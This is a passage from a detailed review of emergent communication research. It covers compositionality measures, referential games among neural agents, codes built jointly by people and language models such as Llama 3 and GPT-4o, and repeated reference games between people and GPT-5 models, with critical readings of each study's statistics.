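The second code is more orderly than −0.5 suggests. Its last letter always gives the shape, with "a" for circles and "b" for squares. Only the first letter's meaning depends on the shape, since "a" means red for a circle and blue for a square.

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two measures that look for particular kinds of order. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message is informative about only one attribute:

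posdis = average over positions of [I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s).

Here s is the symbol in a given position, and H(s) is its entropy, a measure of how much it varies. I(s; a₁) is the mutual information between the symbol and the attribute most closely related to it, or how much knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about that attribute. I(s; a₂) is the same for the second most closely related attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces s with the number of times each symbol occurs in a message, so order doesn't matter.

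| Measure | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 |

The second code does better on the last measure because a message with two "a"s or none always means red, and a message with one "a" always means blue. In the first code, "ab" and "ba" contain the same letters but refer to objects that differ in both colour and shape.

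The measures also gave different rankings in real experiments. Across the codes that Chaabouni and colleagues trained, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was only 0.08, so a researcher's conclusion about which code was more compositional could depend on which measure they used. Boldt and Mortensen cite Lowe and colleagues (2019) and Korbak and colleagues (2020) as comparisons of the measures' quality. Korbak and colleagues found that most measures fail to detect the more sophisticated ways of combining meanings.

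### Structure and the ability to describe new objects

Researchers often value compositionality because it should let agents describe things they have never seen. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with objects that had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They held back 10% of the combinations for testing. The receiver had to reproduce the object's attributes from the message instead of choosing among candidates.

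When there were enough possible objects, agents described the new combinations almost perfectly. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing broad conclusions from failures in small experiments such as the one by Kottur and colleagues.

Success with new combinations did not depend on having a compositional code. In one setting, codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. Chaabouni and colleagues also tested whether accuracy correlated with each of the three measures in every setting. They found a significant correlation (p < 0.01) in just 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce with three tests per setting. With only ten runs, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at this level, so these tests could have missed moderate relationships. The wide range of topographic similarities among successful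 codes is stronger evidence.

Later results are mixed. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) reports that topographic similarity predicts success with new objects when the dataset is large enough. But in *Emergent Communication*, where agents played with photographs, changes in training that improved success with new pictures did not consistently raise topographic similarity. Judging how much two photographs differ in meaning is harder than counting differences in colour and shape.

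Chaabouni and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they taught finished codes to new networks. The new networks learned more compositional codes more easily, even if their design differed from that of the original agents. This fits the example with circles and squares, though the learners were networks rather than people.

Success and topographic similarity are also measured within the game, as *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) points out, so neither directly shows whether a code is useful outside it. One alternative is to score a code by how well a program can translate it into a human language. That score would also depend on the translator, and people may still be unable to read the code without one.

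### Games about sets of objects

A sender may be able to identify one picture by its exact shade or a patch of pixels. That becomes harder if it has to describe what several pictures have in common. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, compared three games:

- In the reference game, there is one target, which appears several times among the distractors.
- In the set game, the targets are different examples of a concept, such as several red triangles, and both agents see the same pictures.
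- In the concept game, the targets are again examples of a concept, but each agent sees its own set of pictures.

The receiver decided separately whether each picture was a target, so guessing would give 50%. Half the pictures were targets.

| Pictures | Game | Success with new concepts | Entropy of messages for a concept | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Reference | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
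| Coloured shapes | Set | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Coloured shapes | Concept | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Birds | Concept | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

Low entropy means the sender used mostly the same messages for a given concept. Adjusted mutual information measures how well messages and concepts correspond, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Agents in the reference game won most often but had the least consistent codes. In the concept game, by contrast, the sender usually described red triangles with the same five-symbol message.

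The rows are harder to compare because the reference game with shapes used only 30 concepts, such as "red triangle", while the other two games used 312, adding concepts such as "blue or rectangle". But Mu and Goodman also tested all the agents on the reference game. Those trained on it had a topographic similarity of 0.00, compared with 0.42 for those trained on sets and 0.63 for those trained on concepts, so training on sets or concepts did produce more structured codes.

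Topographic similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.09 when the same agents played the concept game, possibly because Mu and Goodman measured the distance between concepts by comparing their logical formulas word by word. "Red" and "not red" are only one word apart, though no object fits both. Topographic similarity therefore depends on the items and the definition of distance as well as on the code.

Mu and Goodman also tested structure more directly. They trained a network to combine the sender's messages for two simple concepts, such as "green" and "triangle", into a message for both. The network then wrote messages for combinations it had not seen, and they gave these messages to the trained receiver. In the concept game, the receiver was right 70% of the time with these messages, compared with 84% for the sender's own messages and 56% for the sender's messages about the most similar other concept.

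So the code had some rules for combining meanings, but a person wouldn't necessarily recognise them. One message for "green triangle" used symbols from the message for "green" and none from the message for "triangle". Based on the measures, Mu and Goodman describe the codes as more interpretable, but they acknowledge that the rules for combining messages are not particularly interpretable.

### Matching symbols to human categories

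Researchers can also compare symbols with categories that people already use, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with purity. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (*Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, 2021) did this on a much larger scale. Their agents trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, using vision networks that had not learned from human labels. The sender chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs.

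In some versions, the program cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's pictures separately. The researchers then repeated Bouchacourt and Baroni's test with random noise and compared the symbols with the photographs' category labels in two ways. Normalised mutual information measures how well symbols and categories predict each other. The other measure is how close the categories that share a symbol are in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

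| Pictures during training | Vision networks | Success with photographs | Success with noise | Normalised mutual information | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance | Not above chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 | 0.15 |

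Random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Agents trained on altered pictures could not communicate about noise at all, so their codes no longer relied on the low-level details that had worked before. They also did somewhat worse with photographs, so selecting the code with the highest success rate would have favored the one with no detectable link to human categories.

The 0.58 is less impressive than it looks because this version of mutual information does not subtract the score expected by chance. If a sender assigned all 2,048 symbols at random and equally often to the 50,000 test photographs, each symbol would go with only about 24 photographs, and the score would be about 0.51. The chance level for the real code would be lower if the sender used some symbols much more than others. Dessì and colleagues checked that the scores were significantly above chance, but the size of the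 link is hard to judge from 0.58 alone. The rise in WordNet similarity from 0.08 to 0.18 is easier to interpret.

Some symbols matched ideas that people would easily recognise but that have no single English word, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. A comparison with standard categories would understate how interpretable these symbols are. Other symbols were vaguer, such as one for man-made objects with simple flat shapes. A person who had seen examples of each symbol might be able to use the first kind but struggle with the second. Dessì and colleagues call the code partially interpretable, and say researchers still need to test whether it is interpretable enough for people to work with.

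### Do the measures track what people can do?

The best evidence that topographic similarity matters to people comes from artificial languages. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) compared how people and networks learned ten languages with topographic similarity scores from 0.09 to 0.85. In an earlier experiment, groups of people had invented these languages to describe four shapes moving in different directions. Each language had labels for 23 scenes. In the most structured languages, part of a label gave the shape and another part gave the direction.

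The human results came from 100 people, ten for each language, who studied the labels, practised with feedback and then named familiar and new scenes. Galke and colleagues gave the same task to 1,000 small networks, and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the labelled scenes in its prompt. All three kinds of learner named new scenes more systematically when the language was more structured.

This result is partly built into the measurement. Galke and colleagues counted new labels as systematic if similar scenes had similar labels, which is nearly the definition of topographic similarity. A learner who copies the pattern of a structured language will therefore score high, while an unstructured language has no pattern to copy. Comparing learners with each other gives more independent evidence. When the language was more structured, people's labels for new scenes were more like each other's and more like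 the networks'. For one scene in the most structured language, a person wrote "smut-tkk", a small network "smut-tk" and GPT-3.5 "smut-ttk". When people misremembered a label, their version also tended to be closer to the correct one if the language was structured.

These results support using topographic similarity to predict how easily people will learn a code. They do not show that people can read a high-scoring code without training, because every participant studied the labels first. People had also invented all ten languages, so the languages had the kind of structure people find natural. Codes from neural agents may get the same score through patterns that people would not notice.

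When researchers have used both computed scores and human receivers, the results have sometimes diverged. In the 2020 experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, people did no better with messages that a language model scored as more like English. ClipCap's captions became more useful to people while becoming less similar to the website's human-written ones.

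## Invented codes shared between people and language models

Unlike networks that start with no language, a language model has already learned the patterns of human writing. It can also learn a small code from about a dozen examples in its prompt (the text it continues or answers) without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. A person and a model can therefore build a code together in about an hour. Models can also invent words on their own, so researchers can test how well people understand those words without practice.

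### A code made by a person and a model

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of people, pairs of language models, and pairs of one person and one model. They tested 15 pairs of each kind, with 45 people in all. The model was Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The players had to refer to 27 simple pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three amounts (one, two or three copies of the shape). As in Kirby's experiments, the language began as random labels with no structure, such as "watopo" and "pikuku". The experiment took people about 70 minutes.

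1. Each player studied 15 of the pictures with their labels and practised matching them, then did both again.
2. Each player typed a label for each of the 15 pictures.
3. The partners played four rounds of 30 games. The sender typed a label for the target, and the receiver picked one of four pictures. The players alternated roles, and each described every picture once per round.
4. Each player separately labelled all 27 pictures, including the 12 they had not studied.

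People could type only a few letters of the alphabet, so they could not use English words. Llama's prompt had a line of text in place of each picture, such as shape 2, colour orange, amount 1, word "giniwite". To name a picture, Llama completed a line that had no word yet. To guess which picture a word referred to, it assigned a probability to each candidate, and the program chose the most probable one. During the games, the program added new words to the prompt as they came into use and marked whether the last exchange about each picture had succeeded.

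People found the starting language hard. After studying it, they matched 47.0% of labels correctly and reproduced only 10.4% exactly. Llama matched 97.3%, but it had the answers in its prompt at this stage and had to do little more than look them up. It still reproduced only 45.3% of the labels exactly.

Pairs of people soon replaced most of the labels and kept only fragments. Some pairs began to show amounts by repetition, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

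| Pair | Success | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | 51.8% | 0.36 |
| Two people, last round | 79.8% | 0.73 |
| Person and Llama | 66.2% | 0.55 |

The researchers do not state which rounds the 66.2% covers, but it is probably the last round, because they discuss final performance next. If so, the mixed pairs scored 13.6 points lower than the human pairs. With only 15 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 26 points. The mixed pairs clearly did better than guessing and probably did worse than the human pairs. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in games played in ordinary language.

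The 66.2% also combines games in which the person was the receiver with games in which Llama was, so it doesn't show how often people understood Llama, which is what a human-receiver test measures. The average would be about the same if people understood Llama 57% of the time and Llama understood people 75% of the time as it would if both had scored 66%.

The researchers told everyone that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 people who played with Llama believed it. Success did not differ significantly between those nine and the other six, though a large difference could go undetected in groups this small.

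### Were the shared codes more human-like?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the labels that players produced at the end. Codes from pairs of people and pairs of models differed in several ways, and they found the mixed pairs' codes closer to the human ones:

| Property of the final labels | Two people | Two models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that were unique | 84% | 62% | Closer to two people |
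| Length | Shorter | Longer | Closer to two people |
| Reuse of the same letter sequences | Less | More | Closer to two people |
| Order of the parts within a label | Somewhat flexible | More fixed | Closer to two people |

For 27 pictures, 84% is about 23 different labels and 62% is about 17. If the program draws the three distractors at random from the other 14 pictures in the game, a target that shares its label with one other picture will appear alongside that picture in about 21% of rounds. The receiver then has to guess between the two, so using a shared label lowers the chance of success by only about 11 percentage points. Llama pairs with a greater number of distinct labels succeeded more often, but the relationship was weak.

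The researchers suggest that the duplicates may have arisen because the instruction that success was important was too weak, or because the models relied on regularities in the distractors that people would not notice. In an earlier study with models alone, *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2025), a code became easier to learn when one generation of models passed it to the next, but it could lose many of its distinctions. The same happened in Kirby's first chains of human learners.

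Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more flexible partner, because the mixed codes moved towards human preferences. Averaging could explain part of this shift. In their analysis of success, the researchers averaged each measure over both players. If they did the same with the final labels, half of the labels behind a mixed pair's score came from the person, so the score would look partly human even if Llama had not adapted. If neither player adapted, the share of unique labels would be 73%, halfway between 84% and 62%. Only a share clearly above that would suggest that Llama had moved towards the person. Scoring the two players' labels separately would show whether it had.

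The sample is also small for a claim about resemblance. With 15 pairs, a test may fail to detect even a fairly large difference between mixed and human codes.

The biggest limitation is that people played with only one model. *Collaborative meaning-making*, Kouwenhoven's doctoral thesis (2025), also reports games between copies of three smaller models. These models learned the starting labels about as well as Llama 3 70B but had more trouble communicating, and pairs of the smallest OLMo-2 model, with 7 billion weights, could not reliably do better than guessing. A model that learns the starting labels well may therefore still be unable to use a code with a partner. Kouwenhoven acknowledges that the results depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and how the program selects the model's output. The experiment with people shows that one language model and a person can develop a working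 code, but another model might adapt less or require the person to do more of the work.

The task also suited a language model. Llama received each picture already divided into shape, colour and amount, so it could not rely on an obscure feature of the image the way the networks in the photograph games did. It read the labels in short chunks, which may have helped it connect part of a label with part of a meaning.

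### Structured codes worked better

Pairs succeeded more often when their codes had higher topographic similarity, a measure of the extent to which similar meanings get similar messages. This held for all three kinds of pair, and among pairs of people, differences in topographic similarity accounted for 71% of the variation in success. People also labelled the 12 unfamiliar pictures more consistently if their code was more structured.

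The statistical model treated each pair's four rounds as independent, so the results look more certain than they are. But even if a pair's four rounds carried no more information than one, the effect among human pairs would be nearly five times its standard error.

It is less clear whether structure caused success or the reverse. A structured code is easier to remember and extend, which should help players succeed. But players who understand each other also have less reason to keep changing their labels, which gives a structured code time to develop.

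A higher topographic similarity also did not mean a more human-like code. Pairs of models scored higher than mixed pairs, even though the mixed pairs' codes looked more human in other ways. One reason may be that duplicate labels do not necessarily lower the score. For the red and blue circles and squares in the earlier example, a code that names only the colour scores 0.5, although nobody could use it to tell a red circle from a red square. The second code in that example gave every object its own message but scored −0.5.

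### Reading GPT-4o's flag words

The 15 people in the flag experiment by Carmeli and colleagues did not help create the code. They saw GPT-4o's plain descriptions, single words from its compact language, and messages meant to be hard for outsiders to understand. Like the people, GPT-4o and three other models took the test without being given the invented vocabulary.

| Message from GPT-4o | People | GPT-4o as receiver | Average of the four models |
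|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five ordinary words | 85% | 97% | 80% |
| One word of the compact language | 43% | 71% | 47% |
| Up to five words, meant to be hard for outsiders | 31% | 53% | 33% |

GPT-4o found the flag more often than people did with all three kinds of message, by 12 points with ordinary English, 28 with the compact language and 22 with the messages meant to be obscure. People could still partly understand the obscure messages, finding the flag about three times as often as they would have by guessing.

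Carmeli and colleagues emphasise that people did about as well as the average model, but GPT-4o raises that average considerably. The other three models average about 74%, 40% and 26%, and people did better than that in every row. The results show that GPT-4o could read such codes better than people could, but not that language models in general can.

Carmeli and colleagues suggest two reasons for this lead, GPT-4o's greater skill and its familiarity with its own kind of message, and there is evidence for both. GPT-4o also understood more of Qwen's obscure messages than a second copy of Qwen did (46% against 26%), which points to general skill. In another version of the test, the receiving models had made up their own codes for the same flags but had not seen the sender's. Pixtral, usually the weakest model, then understood 62% of the messages from another copy of itself, up from 22%, while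 GPT-4o's success with Pixtral's messages fell from 34% to 29%. This suggests that two copies of a model can have something in common that a stronger model lacks.

An outsider can misread an invented word that resembles English. In one game with real flags, GPT-4o used "Redcross" for a red flag with a white cross. A receiver with the vocabulary chose the Swiss flag, but a copy of GPT-4o without it looked for a red cross and chose the wrong flag. In another game, "Rondak" meant a red background with a black-outlined circle. An English speaker would be more likely to notice a problem with "Rondak", which gives few clues to its meaning, than with "Redcross", which suggests a definite but wrong one. Either mistake counts as a single error in the score.

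The compact messages were probably difficult partly because they were short. In a separate series of flag games, GPT-4o as receiver succeeded 94% of the time with up to five ordinary words and 78% with one. Its 71% success rate with the compact language is only a little below the one-word rate. GPT-4o also made up 46% of the supposedly ordinary words in the one-word messages. Nobody tested people with single English words for the same flags.

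Each person saw ten messages of each kind, and individual scores varied widely. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that people with better strategies or more experience might do better on the harder messages. The scores for the compact language give little support to this, because their standard deviation was 18 points and chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were equally good. For the obscure messages, the standard deviation was 21 points and chance would produce about 15, so some people may really have been better at those.

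People also never saw the vocabulary. When GPT-4o received it for the obscure messages, its success with them rose from 53% to 98%. The compact vocabularies had only about ten entries, roughly one per flag, so a person could check one in a few seconds. The 43% measures how much the words convey on their own, and people might find the same code easy with the vocabulary beside them.

### Guessing from the sound of a word

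Some invented words suggest their meaning through their sound or length. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simpler task than a referential game. They asked GPT-4 to invent words for 68 meanings in a fictional tribe's language, where words were supposed to sound like what they meant. For example, it produced "looana" for "movement" and "luhoomi" for "intangible". The researchers generated one list with Czech instructions and another with German ones.

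Then 672 Czech and German speakers saw two ordinary words and two invented ones at a time, and were asked to match each invented word to an ordinary one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Language of the instructions to GPT-4 | Czech speakers | German speakers | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 66.7% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| German | 65.8% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 82.2% |

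In an earlier study with the same design, Czech speakers matched 57% to 61% of Turkish, Japanese and Hindi words, so GPT-4's words were easier to guess than words from real but distant languages. GPT-4's words were harder for Czech speakers to guess than words in Latvian (80.3%), which has many words related to Czech ones.

Both models did better than people, as GPT-4o had with the flags, but GPT-4 gained no advantage from having invented the words. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the clues must have been available to any good reader.

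People and models were both more likely to match a pair correctly when the longer invented word corresponded to the longer ordinary word. Of the clues the researchers measured, length was the strongest for the models. GPT-4's explanation for one choice was that "éró" was short, like the Czech word for "again", while "mufutu" was longer, like the word for "cover".

Marklová and colleagues told the models to think about how each word sounded before answering, but told people to use their linguistic intuition, so the comparison was not quite even. People might have come closer to the models if they had received the same advice. The words for each language of instruction also came from a single list, so the higher scores in the second row may reflect those particular words rather than anything about German.

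### Taking part and reading cold

The players in Kouwenhoven's experiment could change the code as they played. If a label was too long or too hard to remember, a person could introduce another and see whether the partner used it. Someone reading GPT-4o's flag words could not change them, much like an overhearer who joins a conversation near its end.

| | Making a code with Llama | Reading GPT-4o's compact words |
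|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Studied 15 labels twice | None |
| Games per person | 120 | 10 |
| Pictures | The same ones in every round | New sets of flags |
| Who made the code | Both players | The model |
| Candidates | 4 | 10 |
| Success, corrected for chance | 0.55 | 0.37 |

People who took part may have scored higher because they influenced the code, but the study period, the repetition or the smaller number of candidates could equally explain the difference. People playing with each other had a corrected score of 0.36 in their first round, even though both partners had studied the same labels. Most of their later success came from what happened during the games.

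An experiment could separate the effect of practice from the effect of helping to make the code. Two groups of newcomers would receive the final labels produced by a person and a language model playing together. One group would interpret the labels without training. They might guess the amount in "pufepufe", but they could not know that it meant green. The other group would first study the labels for as long as the original players had practised. If this group did as well as the player who helped make the code, practice would be enough to explain that player's success. If they did worse, taking part must have helped, perhaps because the code had come to suit that player. Repeating the experiment with labels made by two people and by two models would provide comparisons.

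## Repeated games between people and language models in ordinary language

When both partners use English, neither has to learn a new vocabulary. A person who reads "the ice skater" knows what the words mean and only has to find the figure they fit. Partners can still develop conventions about which words go with which figure, as tangram players do when they shorten a long description to a name. Repeated games test whether a person and a language model can build conventions that both can follow. A model that describes a picture well once may still fail at this, because it also has to use what happened in earlier rounds.

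### Models that followed short names but did not write them

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models that accept text and images, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each game used four similar photographs, and each photograph was the target six times. Hua and Artzi had recordings of 54 games between people, so they could compare the models with human players without recruiting anyone.

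They gave the senders four sets of instructions, each more explicit than the last:

| Instructions | What GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game | Wrote longer messages as the game went on |
| Give no more information than the receiver needs | GPT-4 and Claude wrote shorter messages but kept changing the words |
| Make the messages shorter and shorter | All three shortened them but kept adding new words |
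| Make them shorter and reuse earlier words | All three shortened them and settled on stable wording, as people do |

The other two models mostly repeated their first message for each photograph. GPT-4 was the receiver for every sender, so the experiment did not test how well people would understand the messages.

GPT-4 was better at following conventions than at forming them. As a receiver, it read the human players' messages, which became shorter from round to round. Without a record of earlier rounds, its accuracy fell from 88% to 84%. With the record, and with the photographs shown once under fixed labels, it reached 100%, about the same as people. But when the program reshuffled and relabelled the photographs every round, GPT-4 finished at 91%.

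Hua and Artzi suggest that fixed labels may have let the models ignore the pictures. If "the red kite" referred to photograph B last time, a receiver that sees the same words again can answer B without looking at the photographs. High accuracy in a repeated game can therefore come from matching a description with text from earlier rounds.

### Ten tangrams and fifty rounds

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Cameron Jones, Agnese Lombardi and colleagues had people play with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5. In the first experiment, some students played with each other, others played with GPT-5, and pairs of GPT-5 copies also played together. The researchers recruited 168 students and kept the data from the 109 who finished. Some of the other 59 did not finish because their partner had disconnected.

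Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, and every figure was the target once in each block of ten rounds. The partners swapped roles after every round. The receiver could not reply, but after each choice both players saw the target and the figure the receiver had chosen. GPT-5 had the same instructions as the students, who did not know whether their partner was a person. A receiver guessing at random would be right 10% of the time.

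| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct by the end | Words per message, first block | Words per message, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

All three kinds of pair improved, but the mixed pairs ended with lower accuracy than the human pairs had at the start. The two copies of GPT-5 became almost perfect while writing nearly as much as before. As with the Llama games, the mixed pairs' accuracy combines rounds in which people interpreted the model with rounds in which the model interpreted people, so it does not show how often people understood GPT-5.

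Jones and colleagues also measured how much of its wording a pair reused. For each description of a figure, they counted the different words it shared with the pair's previous description of that figure, then divided by the number of different words in the two descriptions combined. By the last block, this overlap was 0.43 for human pairs, 0.30 for mixed pairs and about twice as high for GPT-5 pairs as for human pairs. The measure favours a sender that never shortens its descriptions, because dropping a word lowers the overlap even when no new word is added. Shortening "leaping dancer" to "dancer", for example, gives an overlap of only 0.5.

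The descriptions also differed in kind. The researchers had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort them into analogies such as "the ice skater", geometric descriptions of the shapes, and mixtures of the two:

| Pair | Analogy | Geometric | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Person and GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 5% | 38% | 57% |

People seem to have changed how they wrote when their partner was GPT-5. Pure analogies made up 24% of the messages in mixed pairs, and the person wrote half of those messages because the partners took turns. Even if people wrote all the pure analogies, they used them in at most 48% of their own messages, down from 68% with a human partner. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. They may have been trying to help a partner that often chose the wrong figure, but longer messages with more geometric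 description are also less likely to turn into short names.

### A prompt that made GPT-5 write more like a person

The second experiment tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. Jones and colleagues wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. They tried the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 and adjusted it until the messages resembled people's. One description started as "leaping dancer" plus a list of body parts and was eventually shortened to "leaping dancer".

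The researchers kept 39 games with the original prompt, 39 with the new, humanlike prompt and 32 between people. With the humanlike prompt, the mixed pairs' messages were no longer than those of human pairs, and 53% of the descriptions were analogies. The mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) but far less accurate than human pairs (z = 9.34), and their wording overlapped less than that of human pairs. Copies of GPT-5 playing each other with the same prompt were brief and very accurate, but this comparison was not preregistered.

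The prompt was more successful at making GPT-5 seem human. Of the people who played with the humanlike GPT-5, 59% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for real human partners. Many people therefore played games that went badly without suspecting that their partner was a machine.

### Baskets and free conversation

Jones's players could not ask questions, which human pairs rely on when a description is unclear. Zeng, Li and colleagues let the partners chat freely in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026). The sender described 12 baskets in order, and the receiver picked them out of a larger set and arranged them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each round, and the partners kept their roles. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting at "none" to make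 it answer quickly.

Fixed roles make it possible to see which direction of communication fails:

| Sender | Receiver | Pairs | Correct in first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

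The third row is a test with human receivers. In the first round, people placed baskets about as accurately using GPT-5.2's descriptions as they did using another person's. But if accuracy fell by 15.3 points a round, it would drop from 85% to about 40% by the fourth.

Much of this fall had little to do with whether people could understand the messages. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. In the third round of one game, the target was a bucket-shaped basket with a dark handle, which the person had already found twice after a long series of questions. GPT-5.2 instead described a basket shaped like a cat's head. The person placed that basket, and the program counted it as an error.

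Human pairs worked out names as they talked. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket after trying several descriptions, and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". GPT-5.2's descriptions stayed long, and as a receiver it often repeated the whole description back and asked for confirmation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing together used about 1,400 words per round throughout. On a five-point scale, people rated human partners' capability above 4.6 and GPT-5.2's below 2.8.

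### Why some model pairs failed and others succeeded

Two copies of GPT-5 rose to 99% on tangrams, while two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% on baskets. Members of both teams investigated the difference together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran the basket game for five rounds with GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5, pairing each model only with a copy of itself.

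The experiment compared two prompts. The implicit prompt, based on the earlier basket experiment, asked the model to be concise but informative. The explicit prompt, based on Jones's humanlike prompt, told the sender to use only one or two words in later rounds. Ten pairs played under each combination of prompt and model.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2, words per round | GPT-5.5, words per round |
|---|---|---|
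| Implicit | 1,251 | 710 |
| Explicit | About 465 | About 173 |

With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5's descriptions fell from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the last. By then, the sender was reusing earlier wording in full, with names such as "tall cylinder", and the pairs placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. With GPT-5.2, the final figure was 92.5%, perhaps because some of its short names fitted more than one basket. A general request to be concise had not been enough for either model, as Hua and Artzi had also found two years earlier.

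Zeng and colleagues conclude that prompting explains why the two original studies disagreed. This is convincing for message length but not for accuracy. Jones's first GPT-5 pairs reached 99% accuracy without being told to be brief, and accuracy in the new basket games was high with both prompts.

Other changes to the basket game are more likely to have restored accuracy. The original version did not show the model the pictures from earlier rounds again, while the new version kept them in the prompt and marked which baskets the receiver had placed correctly. The original instructions were also confusing. They told GPT-5.2 that the baskets were in a different order, but also that "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the baskets were the same. The new prompt said that the same baskets returned in every round. The researchers did not test these changes separately.

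The reasoning setting may also have affected the results. When Zeng and colleagues turned on GPT-5.2's reasoning in follow-up tests, accuracy in the fourth round was 92% to 100%, compared with 77% without it. They saw no steady improvement, and therefore no evidence that the models were building common ground. But pairs that start at 92% or 100% have little room to improve, and each setting had at most two games, so these tests cannot establish whether the models were building common ground.

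The original basket experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models cannot use shared history. It shows that GPT-5.2 failed to do so with that prompt and that record of the game. GPT-5.5 is the only model in these experiments that was released in 2026, and the researchers have not yet reported games between it and people.

### What holds mixed pairs back

One explanation is that people get tired of typing and drop words as soon as they can, while a model has no such reason to be brief. This accounts for the long messages in every experiment without explicit instructions. It cannot account for most of the mixed pairs' errors, because a large gap in accuracy remained after the humanlike prompt brought their messages down to human length.

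A second possibility is that GPT-5 did not adjust after a failure. A sender should keep a description that worked and change one that didn't. In Jones's first experiment, descriptions changed less after a success than after a failure for every combination of sender and receiver except GPT-5 writing for a person, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). With the humanlike prompt, GPT-5's descriptions did depend on earlier success, yet the mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs. So a failure to adjust may have contributed to the result of the first experiment, but it cannot be the main cause of the result with the humanlike prompt.

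Jones and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people and GPT-5 interpret the tangrams differently. Two people, or two copies of one model, start with similar interpretations and can build on them. On this view, the ability to form conventions depends on the combination of partners rather than on either partner alone.

The first block of the tangram game fits this explanation poorly. If GPT-5's descriptions had worked well for GPT-5 itself, a second copy should have picked the right figures from the start. But the two copies were right only 56% of the time, about as often as the mixed pairs and 25 percentage points less often than people. GPT-5 may have been bad at connecting descriptions with abstract figures, whoever wrote the descriptions.

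Two copies could still have reached 99% by recognising repeated text. After the first block, the receiver had a record of each description and the figure it referred to. When nearly the same 56 words came up again, it could match them with the earlier description and look for the same figure, without working out how the words fitted the shapes. A person would have to memorise ten long descriptions to do this.

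Jones and colleagues argue that the low score in the first block shows the copies built real conventions during the game and did not merely start out alike. The score does show that the copies learned something, but two copies may describe a figure in similar words even if neither can reliably find it from those words. Comparing descriptions from different pairs of GPT-5 copies would show how much of the shared wording came from the game.

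Memory for text explains less of the second experiment, because a name like "leaping dancer" is easy for people to remember. The partners may have struggled there because they kept separate names. They took turns as sender, so a name became shared only if the other partner adopted it, and the low overlap suggests that this happened less often than between people. In the first experiment, too, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 puzzle experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley that found a similar imbalance: people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

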